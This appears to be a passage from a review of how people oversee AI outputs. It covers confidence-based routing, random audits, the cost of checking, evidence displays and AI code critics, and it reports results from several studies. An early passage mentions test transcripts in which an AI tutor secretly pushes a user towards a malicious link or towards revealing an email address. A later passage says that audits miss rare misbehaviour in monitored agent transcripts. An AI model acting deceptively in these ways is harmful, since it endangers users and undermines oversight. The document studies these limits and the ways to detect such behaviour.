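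On the deception transcripts, delegation got all 17 items wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people never got to judge the deception. Across all 952 test items, neither form of help improved on the 0.4-point gain from routing to unaided people.

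In the conversations with hidden agendas, people caught manipulation that the AI missed, such as steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as disguised links. Sending each kind of threat to whichever is better at catching it might therefore work where routing by confidence doesn't. However, Xu and colleagues noticed the pattern only after the experiment and haven't tested it.

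### How much review each system needs

In the audit of patient records described earlier, Chatrath and colleagues routed each case by the confidence percentage that the agent put in its own report. To find the threshold that would meet the 76% target with the least human review, they used this formula:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

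They chose each system's threshold on 375 cases, aiming five points above the target, and then tested it on another 375. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached 76%. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46% did without it. An organisation that tunes a threshold on past cases and assumes it will hold for new ones will often miss its reliability target.

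The table shows seven of the 16 systems. Its last column gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify.

| System | Accuracy without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to a person | Reviewer success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
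| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 76.0% |

Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC are almost uncorrelated (−0.12), so it isn't necessarily easier to choose which of a more accurate AI's outputs to send to a person.

Some systems report very few distinct confidence levels, which limits where the review threshold can be set. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five, and the only way to meet the target was to send every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus has the best AUROC but needs nearly twice as much review as the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshoots the target by 11 points. Comparisons at a single target are therefore noisy.

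The last column is a check on the paper's assumption that reviewers succeed 90% of the time. Sonnet 5 would still qualify with considerably weaker reviewers than GPT-5.4 would need. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that routed cases may be harder than average, and the fact-checking study supports this. Its human majority scored 80.6% on all sentences but 71.3% on the routed ones.

A target of 76% is also modest for medical records. By the paper's figures, about 16% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5 would issue without review were wrong, as were about 22% of GPT-5.4's. When the team raised the target to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. On this task, routing spared people most of the reviewing only when the target was close to what the AI could achieve by itself.

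### Auditing the outputs that nobody reads

The errors among the 1,638 unseen sentences can be counted because the researchers had a trusted label for each one. An organisation that routes real work has no such labels, and its reviewers never see the outputs that pass the threshold. It can still estimate the error rate among those outputs with a *random audit*, in which someone carefully checks a random sample of them. The sample has to be random because an auditor who picked only the lowest-confidence outputs would learn about errors near the threshold but nothing about high-confidence mistakes.

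Suppose a share *p* of the unread outputs is faulty. The chance that *n* random ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the audit finds no errors, any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to believe. Setting the chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. To show that at most 1% are faulty, an auditor needs to check about 300 outputs and find no errors. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

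A person checking a random sample finds errors sooner when the error rate is high. At the fact-checking study's error rate of 7.6%, a random sample of 38 sentences has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the auditor recognises every faulty output. If she detects a fraction *d* of them, a clean audit supports an upper bound on the fault rate of only about 3/(*n* × *d*). At the 45% rate at which programmers detected silent defects in the experiment described earlier, finding no faults in 300 outputs would show only that at most about 2.2% are faulty. People also miss the most faults when most of what they read is sound, as it is in an audit of cleared outputs. The auditor therefore needs more time per output than a routine reviewer, and some planted errors to measure her detection rate.

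Auditing some of the outputs that were not sent to a person uses some of the capacity that routing freed. If the raters had also audited a tenth of the 1,638 sentences not sent to them, they would have checked 444 in total, or one in every 4.3 sentences instead of one in every 6.9.

Audits also reveal little about rare events. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses AI companies' own reports to describe how they review their AI agents' activity. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If people also read 300 unflagged transcripts at random, they would read seven times as many as they do now. Even if they found no faults in those 300, half a million or more transcripts could still be faulty every week. Showing that the rate is below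 one in a million would take about three million clean transcripts. Audits of a practical size can measure ordinary mistakes, but the company depends on its monitors to catch rare and serious misbehaviour.

### When a check is worth the time

Once an audit has put a figure on the error rate, someone has to decide whether it is low enough to stop checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. In his example, an AI drafts a brief with nine figures from company accounts. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client costs ten hours, or 600 minutes, to sort out. If the check catches every error, it pays when

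error rate × 600 minutes > 27 minutes

which means an error rate above 27/600, or 4.5%. Below that, it is cheaper to accept the occasional loss. By the 3/*n* rule, about 67 clean drafts would show that the AI is under the threshold.

A reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents only half of the loss, so the threshold for sending her an output doubles from 4.5% to 9%. The worse she is at finding errors, the fewer outputs are worth sending her. The calculation also assumes that she doesn't introduce errors of her own. In the fact-checking study, the verdicts that the raters didn't see were wrong 7.6% of the time. That is above the 4.5% threshold, but replacing those verdicts with the raters' own would have made the results worse even if the raters had worked for free.

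A reviewer doesn't have to choose between a full check and none. Lijo also models how long a check should last, assuming that each further minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. If *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, the best checking time is

*κ* × ln(*q* / *q*₀)

where *q* is the error rate and *q*₀ is the rate below which checking doesn't pay. With *κ* at 5 minutes and *q*₀ at 0.85%, a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong deserves about 12 minutes, and one with a 1% chance less than a minute. A confidence score could therefore set the length of each review instead of dividing the outputs into read and unread. In this model, if someone always checks for the best length of time, the same share of all drafts goes out with an error however good the AI is, until it is good enough to leave unchecked. Before that point, a better AI saves her time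 without reducing the errors that escape.

Lijo tested parts of this on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. An AI model checked drafts with planted errors, and its instructions stated the costs and the error rate. In 96% of the reviews it looked up either every figure or none. It switched from none to all somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%, a range that includes the 4.5% threshold. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% but 30% of the drafts were faulty, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. People may respond less mechanically, but an organisation that applies the same rule with an outdated error rate will skip checks that it should make.

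### Lighter review for low-risk cases

The best field evidence on routing comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the AI group, software rated the risk in each examination, then one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the scores ran from 1 to 10 and that only a 10 led to a second reading.

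*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women in the trial. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. A later analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. With that reduction, the same radiologists could cover about 1.8 times as many women.

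The newest results concern *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. Many of them were invisible or absent at the time of the screening, but they are the nearest equivalent to escaped errors. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than the standard. A cautious interpretation is that radiologists doing their normal job did much less work without missing more cancers, so AI support increased how much they could reliably check.

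In MASAI, a person still read every examination, so the trial doesn't show that low-scoring cases can safely go unread. The saving came from dropping the second reader, whereas most AI outputs have at most one reviewer to begin with. The remaining reader is needed because the software doesn't give every cancer its top score. In Norwegian data, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so about one in eight scored lower. It gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers. MASAI also can't separate the effect of routing from that of decision support, and either could have led radiologists to the additional cancers.

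Radiologists look for one known disease, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed, but a wrong sentence or a silent defect in code may never be found. The MASAI software also scored images it hadn't made. When an AI scores its own outputs, the gap in knowledge that caused an error can also make it confident, as GPT-5-mini was about the deceptive transcripts. A separate AI scorer might avoid some of this misplaced confidence, though two models with similar training may share the same gaps.

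Even in mammography, a threshold may not work in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The data from those sites differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. Replacing an AI model can also immediately change the error rate of its outputs and what their confidence scores mean, so an organisation that does this would have to set the threshold again and start a new audit.

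## Showing the reviewer evidence instead of a verdict

Routing leaves the reviewer with the outputs the AI is least likely to judge correctly. The AI's verdicts on these outputs are unreliable, but the pages it found while working on them may still be the ones she needs. A tool can show her those pages without the verdict, so she spends less time searching but still has to decide for herself.

### From a sentence to its sources

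The AI rater that Jain and colleagues used for routing can also serve as an evidence tool, because it records each stage of its work. Their worked example concerns vitamin C in strawberries:

1. The rater splits the sentence into claims. Here there are two: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily intake.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim, with about five results per search.
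3. It selects the most relevant quotes and lists them with links. A separate program checks that every quote matches the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the quotes imply for each claim, citing them by number.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

An evidence display shows the reviewer the results of steps 2 and 3 and hides the rest. In the strawberry example, she would see three quotes. One gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, another gives 58.8 mg for 100 g of strawberries, and a third gives a range of 5 to 50 mg. In its explanation of the second claim, the AI uses the 58.8 mg figure and ignores the range, and it rates the claim "accurate" with 95% confidence. She can see from the quotes that the sources disagree, and that at the bottom of the range 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The quotes save her from looking up the numbers,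 but she would still have to decide how much counts as significant.

The word-for-word check shows only that the AI didn't invent the quote. The source may still be unreliable, or the AI may have passed over a page that says the opposite.

The time such a tool can save depends on how much of the work is searching. Suppose a reviewer spends 60% of her time searching and 40% judging what she finds. If the tool removed all the searching, she could check 2.5 times as many outputs. If reading the tool's quotes took half as long as searching, she could check about 1.4 times as many. If she read the quotes and then searched anyway because she didn't trust them, each output would take 30% longer than without the tool.

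### Quotes with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of the AI rater's output help people by splitting crowd workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the output, and the others saw different parts of it. All the groups judged sentences on which the rater had low confidence. The results below are for the 280 sentences that routing would send to people.

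| What the raters saw | Correct overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper gives two numbers for the group that worked alone. A figure caption gives 69.3%, which the previous section used, but the statistical results give 67.3%, which also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% in the last row is calculated from the other two numbers in that row.

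Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (the difference between 64.0% and 61.5% accuracy could be chance). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people even more accurate when the AI was right, but they misjudged more than half of the sentences the AI got wrong. People working alone judged most of those sentences correctly.

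Raters still relied too much on the AI when they saw its confidence score, whether it came with the full output or only a verdict. A verdict alone also lowered their accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, though not significantly. The screen warned all raters that the verdict could be wrong. In a further test, overreliance on the full output was no lower when the team offered a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

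Two other displays helped little. People who saw search results without selected quotes scored 68.7%, which suggests that picking out the relevant passage matters. Another group saw two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't, and scored 64.9%. This group showed no overreliance, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read as any other group and ignored it.

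An AI can find good sources and misread them, in which case its quotes still point the reviewer to the right answer. This helps explain why evidence from an AI with the wrong answer does no harm. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, and they note that this does not measure the quality of the quotes. The 64.0% therefore combines sentences with good evidence and sentences with misleading evidence. A tool whose mistakes came mostly from bad searches might well do harm even if it showed no verdict.

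Every form of help made raters slower. Search results alone slowed them most, and quotes also added considerable time, perhaps because people followed the links. Quotes made the raters' judgements more accurate but reduced the number they completed per hour. The raters were paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity, so they had little reason to hurry.

Showing reviewers evidence can still increase reliable capacity if the limit on errors is strict. Routing alone left 10.7% of the verdicts wrong, just over a 10% limit. In a follow-up, 264 raters judged the doubtful sentences with the help of quotes, and the combined system left 8.7% wrong. However, anyone from the earlier experiments could take part in the follow-up, so some of the improvement probably came from practice.

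### What changed with practice

A third wave of the study suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Without help, raters from the same pool, many of whom had done the task before, were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score significantly reduced accuracy, to 70.0%.

With unaided raters, routing now left 9.7% of all verdicts wrong, so practice alone was enough to meet the 10% limit. The figure was 9.5% when raters saw quotes and 11.1% when they saw the full output and confidence score.

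Jain and colleagues conclude that help has to change as raters improve. A practised rater presumably finds the same pages herself, so she gains little from having them ready, while a wrong verdict can still mislead her. But the mix of sentences also changed between waves. In the second wave, people saw only low-confidence sentences, on which the AI was often wrong. In the third, they worked on the whole set, where it was right 87.7% of the time. A run of correct verdicts gives people good reason to trust the next one, which may have made the full output more harmful on low-confidence sentences. The study can't show which explanation is right. The third wave is probably the better guide for people who review all day, since they too are practised and mostly see correct outputs.

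### Citations in a court file

The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for the Los Angeles court searches only the filings in one case. Software first converts the scanned pages to text. For each legal requirement, the assistant retrieves the 4 or 10 most relevant pages, and an AI model (GPT-4.1) copies out the passages that bear on the requirement. A program then looks for each passage in the original filing and discards any it can't find. The model uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and a short explanation with citations. The reviewer can click on a citation to open the page, usually with the passage highlighted.

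The reviewer thus gets both a verdict and evidence, a combination that led to overreliance in the fact-checking study but worked much better here. The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, for 204 reviews in each group. Students with the assistant were 6.0% (5.3 percentage points) more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They spent about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49, so they checked 1.35 times as many requirements an hour.

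The number of defects caught in the last column is calculated from published rates.

| Requirement | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Time saved | Defects caught, alone and with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 34% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
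| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% | 3 and 3 of 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% | no defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% | no defects |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% | 11 and 17 of 18 |

The accuracy gains are statistically significant for the first three requirements, and the time savings are statistically significant for all requirements except the chain of owners and the proof of agreement.

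The last column adds up to 67 of 89 defects caught by students working alone and 75 caught with the assistant, a rise in the detection rate from 75% to 84%. Six of the eight extra catches came from a single requirement. False alarms changed more, falling from roughly 130 to 70 on the five requirements that had defects. A student who can't find a payment date in 55 pages may conclude that it isn't there and reject a valid filing, and the assistant can show her where it is. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from students rejecting fewer valid filings, which helps plaintiffs but not debtors facing a defective claim.

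Worledge and colleagues measured overreliance by counting the cases in which a student accepted a wrong recommendation and a student without the assistant got the same requirement right. They found a few such cases for each requirement, though students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The accuracy lost this way was smaller than the accuracy gained from accepting correct recommendations. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

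The verdicts may have done less harm here because the assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while the fact-checking AI was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. It may also have helped that the students could compare a recommendation with the filing itself, which is easier than deciding which of several websites to believe. But everyone in the assisted group saw both verdicts and citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

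Court staff work under harder conditions than the students did, with less time per case and no checklist of requirements in their standard procedure. Even with the assistant, the students took 4.3 minutes to check seven requirements, while the attorneys have slightly less time to check more than a dozen. The researchers note that a tighter time limit could increase the assistant's effect on errors, because unaided reviewers would have to skip pages, but could reduce the time saved if both groups reached the limit.

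The students were also using an AI to check debt buyers' filings, not checking an AI's own work. If the same kind of AI had written the filing, it might have misread a table while writing, misread it the same way while checking, and cited it in support of its own mistake. The time saving is easier to generalise. Nielsen and colleagues (2024), cited by Worledge and colleagues, found that highlighting passages in legal complaints cut law students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas summaries alone saved no time.

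### Arguments when there is no passage to find

When a reviewer can't settle a decision by quoting a fact such as a date or an amount, a tool can lay out the arguments for and against each option. For example, whether a social media post is criminal incitement to hatred depends on how its words fit a legal definition.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany. Each person went through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to report the illegal ones under the correct provision of German law. One group worked without AI. A second saw a single recommended provision with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the AI was wrong in the third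 group, it gave stronger supporting arguments for the incorrect provision and played down the alternatives.

| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people shown the arguments did far better. The advantage was greatest when the AI's choice was close to the correct one, such as incitement to crime in place of incitement to hatred. These plausible mistakes were the most harmful in the group shown a single recommendation. When the AI suggested something irrelevant, many people noticed without help.

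When the AI was right, the difference in accuracy wasn't significant, but the estimate was too uncertain for the researchers to call the two displays equivalent. The evidence that arguments took longer is also borderline. If the medians are accurate, a person using arguments handles about 15 posts an hour instead of 18.

The display that gives more correct reports overall depends on how often the AI is right. Taking the percentages at face value, a single recommendation gains 4.7 percentage points when the AI is right and loses 28 when it is wrong, so the two displays break even when the AI is right about 86% of the time. Above that, a recommendation gives slightly more correct reports and is faster, but reviewers still miss about twice as many of the AI's errors. An organisation could reasonably prefer it if it cares mainly about average accuracy, but not if it relies on people to catch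 the AI's mistakes.

Sekwenz and colleagues compare the group without AI to the others only on the quality of the written reasons for each report, where no group did reliably better than another. They give no accuracy figure for unaided people, so those people may also have scored 74%, and the arguments may only have avoided the damage done by a wrong recommendation. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the results can't show whether either display causes false alarms.

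In the fact-checking study, showing people two opposing AI outputs didn't help them. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that study compared these people with people working alone, while the other study's comparison group saw a recommendation. Both results suggest that opposing arguments make people less likely to follow an AI when it is wrong, but neither shows that the arguments make people more accurate than they would be without AI.

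### Highlights and uncertainty marks

Evidence can also appear in the AI's answer itself. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI models repeat a question with its key facts tagged, then tag the matching phrases in the answer. The reader sees the pairs highlighted in colour. In one example, a maths problem states that *a* is 10 and that three other variables are zero. In an ordinary answer, the model ignores the zeros and calculates a large number. The highlighted answer shows where each given value enters the calculation.

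These highlights reduced the average time people needed to check an answer from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds, so they could check about 1.3 times as many answers an hour. They also got better at recognising correct answers. But the highlights also tended to make them believe that wrong answers were right, so they caught a smaller share of the errors. A coloured match shows that the AI used a fact from the question, but a wrong answer can use every fact and combine them incorrectly.

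Uncertainty marks instead point to passages the AI is unsure about. The reviewer can concentrate on those passages and skim the rest, which is a kind of routing within a document. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on a method for producing such marks, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Marks based on consistency, like the confidence score used for routing, tend to miss a false claim that the model repeats every time.

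Marks didn't help in an experiment with difficult medical questions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words or word fragments, on relations between concepts and on the whole answer. People were right 65.7% of the time without marks and 64.8%, 64.6% and 61.7% with them, and neither accuracy nor completion time differed significantly. One participant reported carefully checking information through web searches and feeling very confident, yet got half of the questions wrong. A mark can show a reviewer where to look, but she still has to find the answer and recognise it.

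### Does it only work for facts that can be looked up?

The obvious explanation for these results is that evidence helps when a single fact decides the question and the tool can find it. Worledge and colleagues explain their time savings in a similar way. Four of their requirements involve searching many pages for a specific fact: the payment date, the balance, the address or the declaration. Reviewers saved the most time on these four, between 30% and 34%. They saved 7% on the proof of agreement, which is in a predictable place, and 18% on the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning.

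The explanation accounts less well for the errors. The largest rise in detected defects came from comparing the amount requested with the complaint, where the reviewer knows which two documents to open. Students may have forgotten to compare some amounts, or compared them carelessly, until the assistant flagged a mismatch. If so, the verdict helped them more than the quotes did. Students also made 44% fewer mistakes on the chain of owners with the assistant. This could be chance, but it is no evidence that citations fail when a requirement takes reasoning.

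Even when a fact can be looked up, a tool saves effort only if the particular reviewer would have struggled to find the passage. That is more likely with a new employee or a 55-page scan than with an experienced fact-checker and a search engine. In the third wave of the fact-checking study, the sentences were as easy to look up as before, but quotes no longer helped. In the highlighting experiment, the facts were already in the question, so people had almost nothing to search for. With highlights, they still worked faster, and they accepted more wrong answers.

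It therefore seems best to consider saving time and catching errors separately. Evidence saves time when searching is most of the work and the reviewer trusts the tool enough not to repeat the search. It helps her catch errors when she can see that the passage contradicts the claim or doesn't support it. Claims about vitamin C or about dates in a court file often meet both conditions. A hard medical question may meet neither, since a layperson can read the right paper and still not know what it implies for the patient.

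Even with factual questions, evidence makes it easier to confirm that something is present than that it is absent. If the court assistant cites a payment date on page 12, the student can confirm it in seconds. If it reports that the file contains no date, she must search all 55 pages or trust the assistant. Omissions are also hard to catch, because an evidence tool splits an output into the claims it makes, and an omission produces no claim to check. A report on a contract could omit the one clause that matters and still give a genuine quote for every sentence.

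## AI critics that point to possible errors

A *critic* is an AI model that lists possible errors in another model's output. It can point out omissions, which a display of quotes for each claim can't do. The reviewer still has to decide which listed errors are real and find any the critic missed.

### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT quotes passages from an answer and comments on what is wrong with each. OpenAI wanted it to help the contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT learns from their grades even when they are mistaken.

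Most of the training used planted errors:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote and describes it as if he had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, he checks that an existing critic misses each one in at least one of three attempts.
2. He ranks three AI critiques of the altered code alongside his own description. Because he knows where the bug is, he can tell a critique that found it from one that only sounds convincing.
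3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that its critiques score higher with the reward model.

In use, the system generates 28 candidate critiques of an answer and picks the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + weight × number of passages criticised

A larger weight favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would help graders most.

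"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases. A person had already caught each of these errors, so they were probably easier than average for people to find. For the harder bugs, which had been inserted deliberately, contractors preferred the AI critique more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than contractors did. The researchers think this is mainly because contractors working alone made fewer comments.

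However, CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. In a further test, contractors could delete, edit or add to CriticGPT's comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often, so they seem to have contributed mainly by filtering CriticGPT's list.

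CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When contractors reviewed those answers again with CriticGPT's critiques, they substantially lowered the rating of 24%. Second reviewers without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Part of this difference arises because the contractors with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

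### What a critic adds to the reviewer's own search

A reviewer with a critic can catch an error in two ways. The critic flags it and she accepts the flag, or the critic misses it and she finds it herself. Her combined detection rate is

*D* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

where *c* is the share of errors that the critic flags (not, as in the earlier formula, the share of outputs that a person reviews), *a* is the share of true flags that she accepts, and *u* is her detection rate on the errors without a flag.

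Suppose the critic flags 70% of the errors, and the reviewer accepts 90% of those flags and finds 60% of the errors the critic missed. The share of all errors she catches, *D*, is then 0.63 + 0.18, or 0.81. If she stops looking for unflagged errors, the share of them she finds, *u*, falls to zero and *D* falls to 0.63, which is only slightly better than the 0.6 she might manage without a critic.

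False flags take time too. If *t* is the time she spends reading an output, *m* the time to check a flag and *f* the number of false flags per output, then

time per output = *t* + *m* × (*q* × *c* + *f*)

where *q* is again the share of faulty outputs, with one error in each. In the table, 5% of outputs are faulty and a flag takes 2 minutes to check. A full reading takes 4 minutes. A reviewer who checks only the flags still needs 1 minute to see what the output is about.

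| Invented example | Minutes per output | Outputs per hour | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 4 | 15 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Reads everything, one false flag per ten outputs | 4.3 | 14 | 0.81 | 9.5 |
| Reads everything, one false flag per output | 6.1 | 10 | 0.81 | 9.5 |
| Checks only the flags, one false flag per output | 3.1 | 20 | 0.63 | 18.5 |

In this example, the critic slows the reviewer down if she reads everything, and it raises reliable capacity only when the limit on escaped errors is too strict for her to meet alone. With a limit of 2.5%, she gets the highest capacity by checking only the flags, so doing that isn't necessarily careless. But her detection rate then cannot exceed *c* × *a*. If the critic flags half of the errors, she would catch 45% of all errors, fewer than she would without a critic.

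### How many errors do current critics flag?

AI critics have since become ordinary tools for reviewing code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's automated reviewer as a response to code arriving faster than people can thoroughly oversee it. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and that it works much better when it can see the whole code repository instead of only the changed lines. The same model writes and reviews the code, so both steps may have the same gaps in knowledge. Trębacz also named overreliance by developers as a new risk.

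Anthropic uses a similar tool. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's code changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and a person still decides whether to approve each change. According to company figures reported by InfoQ (2026), a review takes about 20 minutes on average, changes of more than 1,000 lines receive an average of 7.5 findings, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

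None of these figures is a detection rate, because they leave out the errors that the tool missed. The 1% isn't quite a false-flag rate either, since an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Correct comments can also waste time. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) says that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security.

Two studies from outside the laboratories do estimate *c*. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), mostly Microsoft researchers, gave AI reviewers 1,000 past code changes from public projects. People had later confirmed a bug in each change, but the reviewers were not told this. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in one of its five most serious comments in 71.9% of cases. A reviewer using a model from five months earlier did so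 in 47.7%.

Human reviewers originally missed some of those bugs, which surfaced only after the change went into the project. The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and 79.6% of those that they had caught. This is encouraging, because a critic is most useful when it flags errors that the person would have missed. However, the score doesn't include a penalty for the AI reviewer's other comments, so it doesn't measure *f*. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

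Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found lower detection rates for a harder kind of error. They used 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a web framework, that had all passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Of these, 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a recheck of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run their own tests, each reviewed every fix at three levels of effort. The best setting rejected 55% of the wrong fixes. Across all 810 reviews, the models rejected 41% of the wrong fixes and 9% of the correct ones.

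In this sample, 88% of the critics' rejections were right, but that figure depends on most of the fixes being wrong. Among all the Django fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, the stricter tests reject only 16.7%. If that share of fixes were wrong and the critics' error rates stayed the same, about half of their rejections would be false. A team that buys a critic because it did well on mostly faulty code may therefore see many more false flags for each real one than it expects.

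One reason for caution about these figures is that two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review. More importantly, for 32 of the 55 fixes counted as wrong, the original request may not require the behaviour that the stricter tests check, so the critics may have been right to accept some of them.

### Developers who start from the AI's comments

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people keep looking for errors that an AI critic hasn't flagged, which the critic's detection rate doesn't show. They planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to real bugs, in 12 short programs. They then analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, with 24 reviews in each of three conditions. Developers worked alone in the first condition, started from GPT-4's comments in the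 second, and in the third started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as the work of an AI.

| | Alone | GPT-4's comments | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time per review | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

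GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers kept 89% of the problems it reported, planted or not. Developers who saw the comments still found no more of the planted problems than developers without help. They reported more problems in total, but two independent developers rated the extra ones from GPT-4 as less severe. One bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

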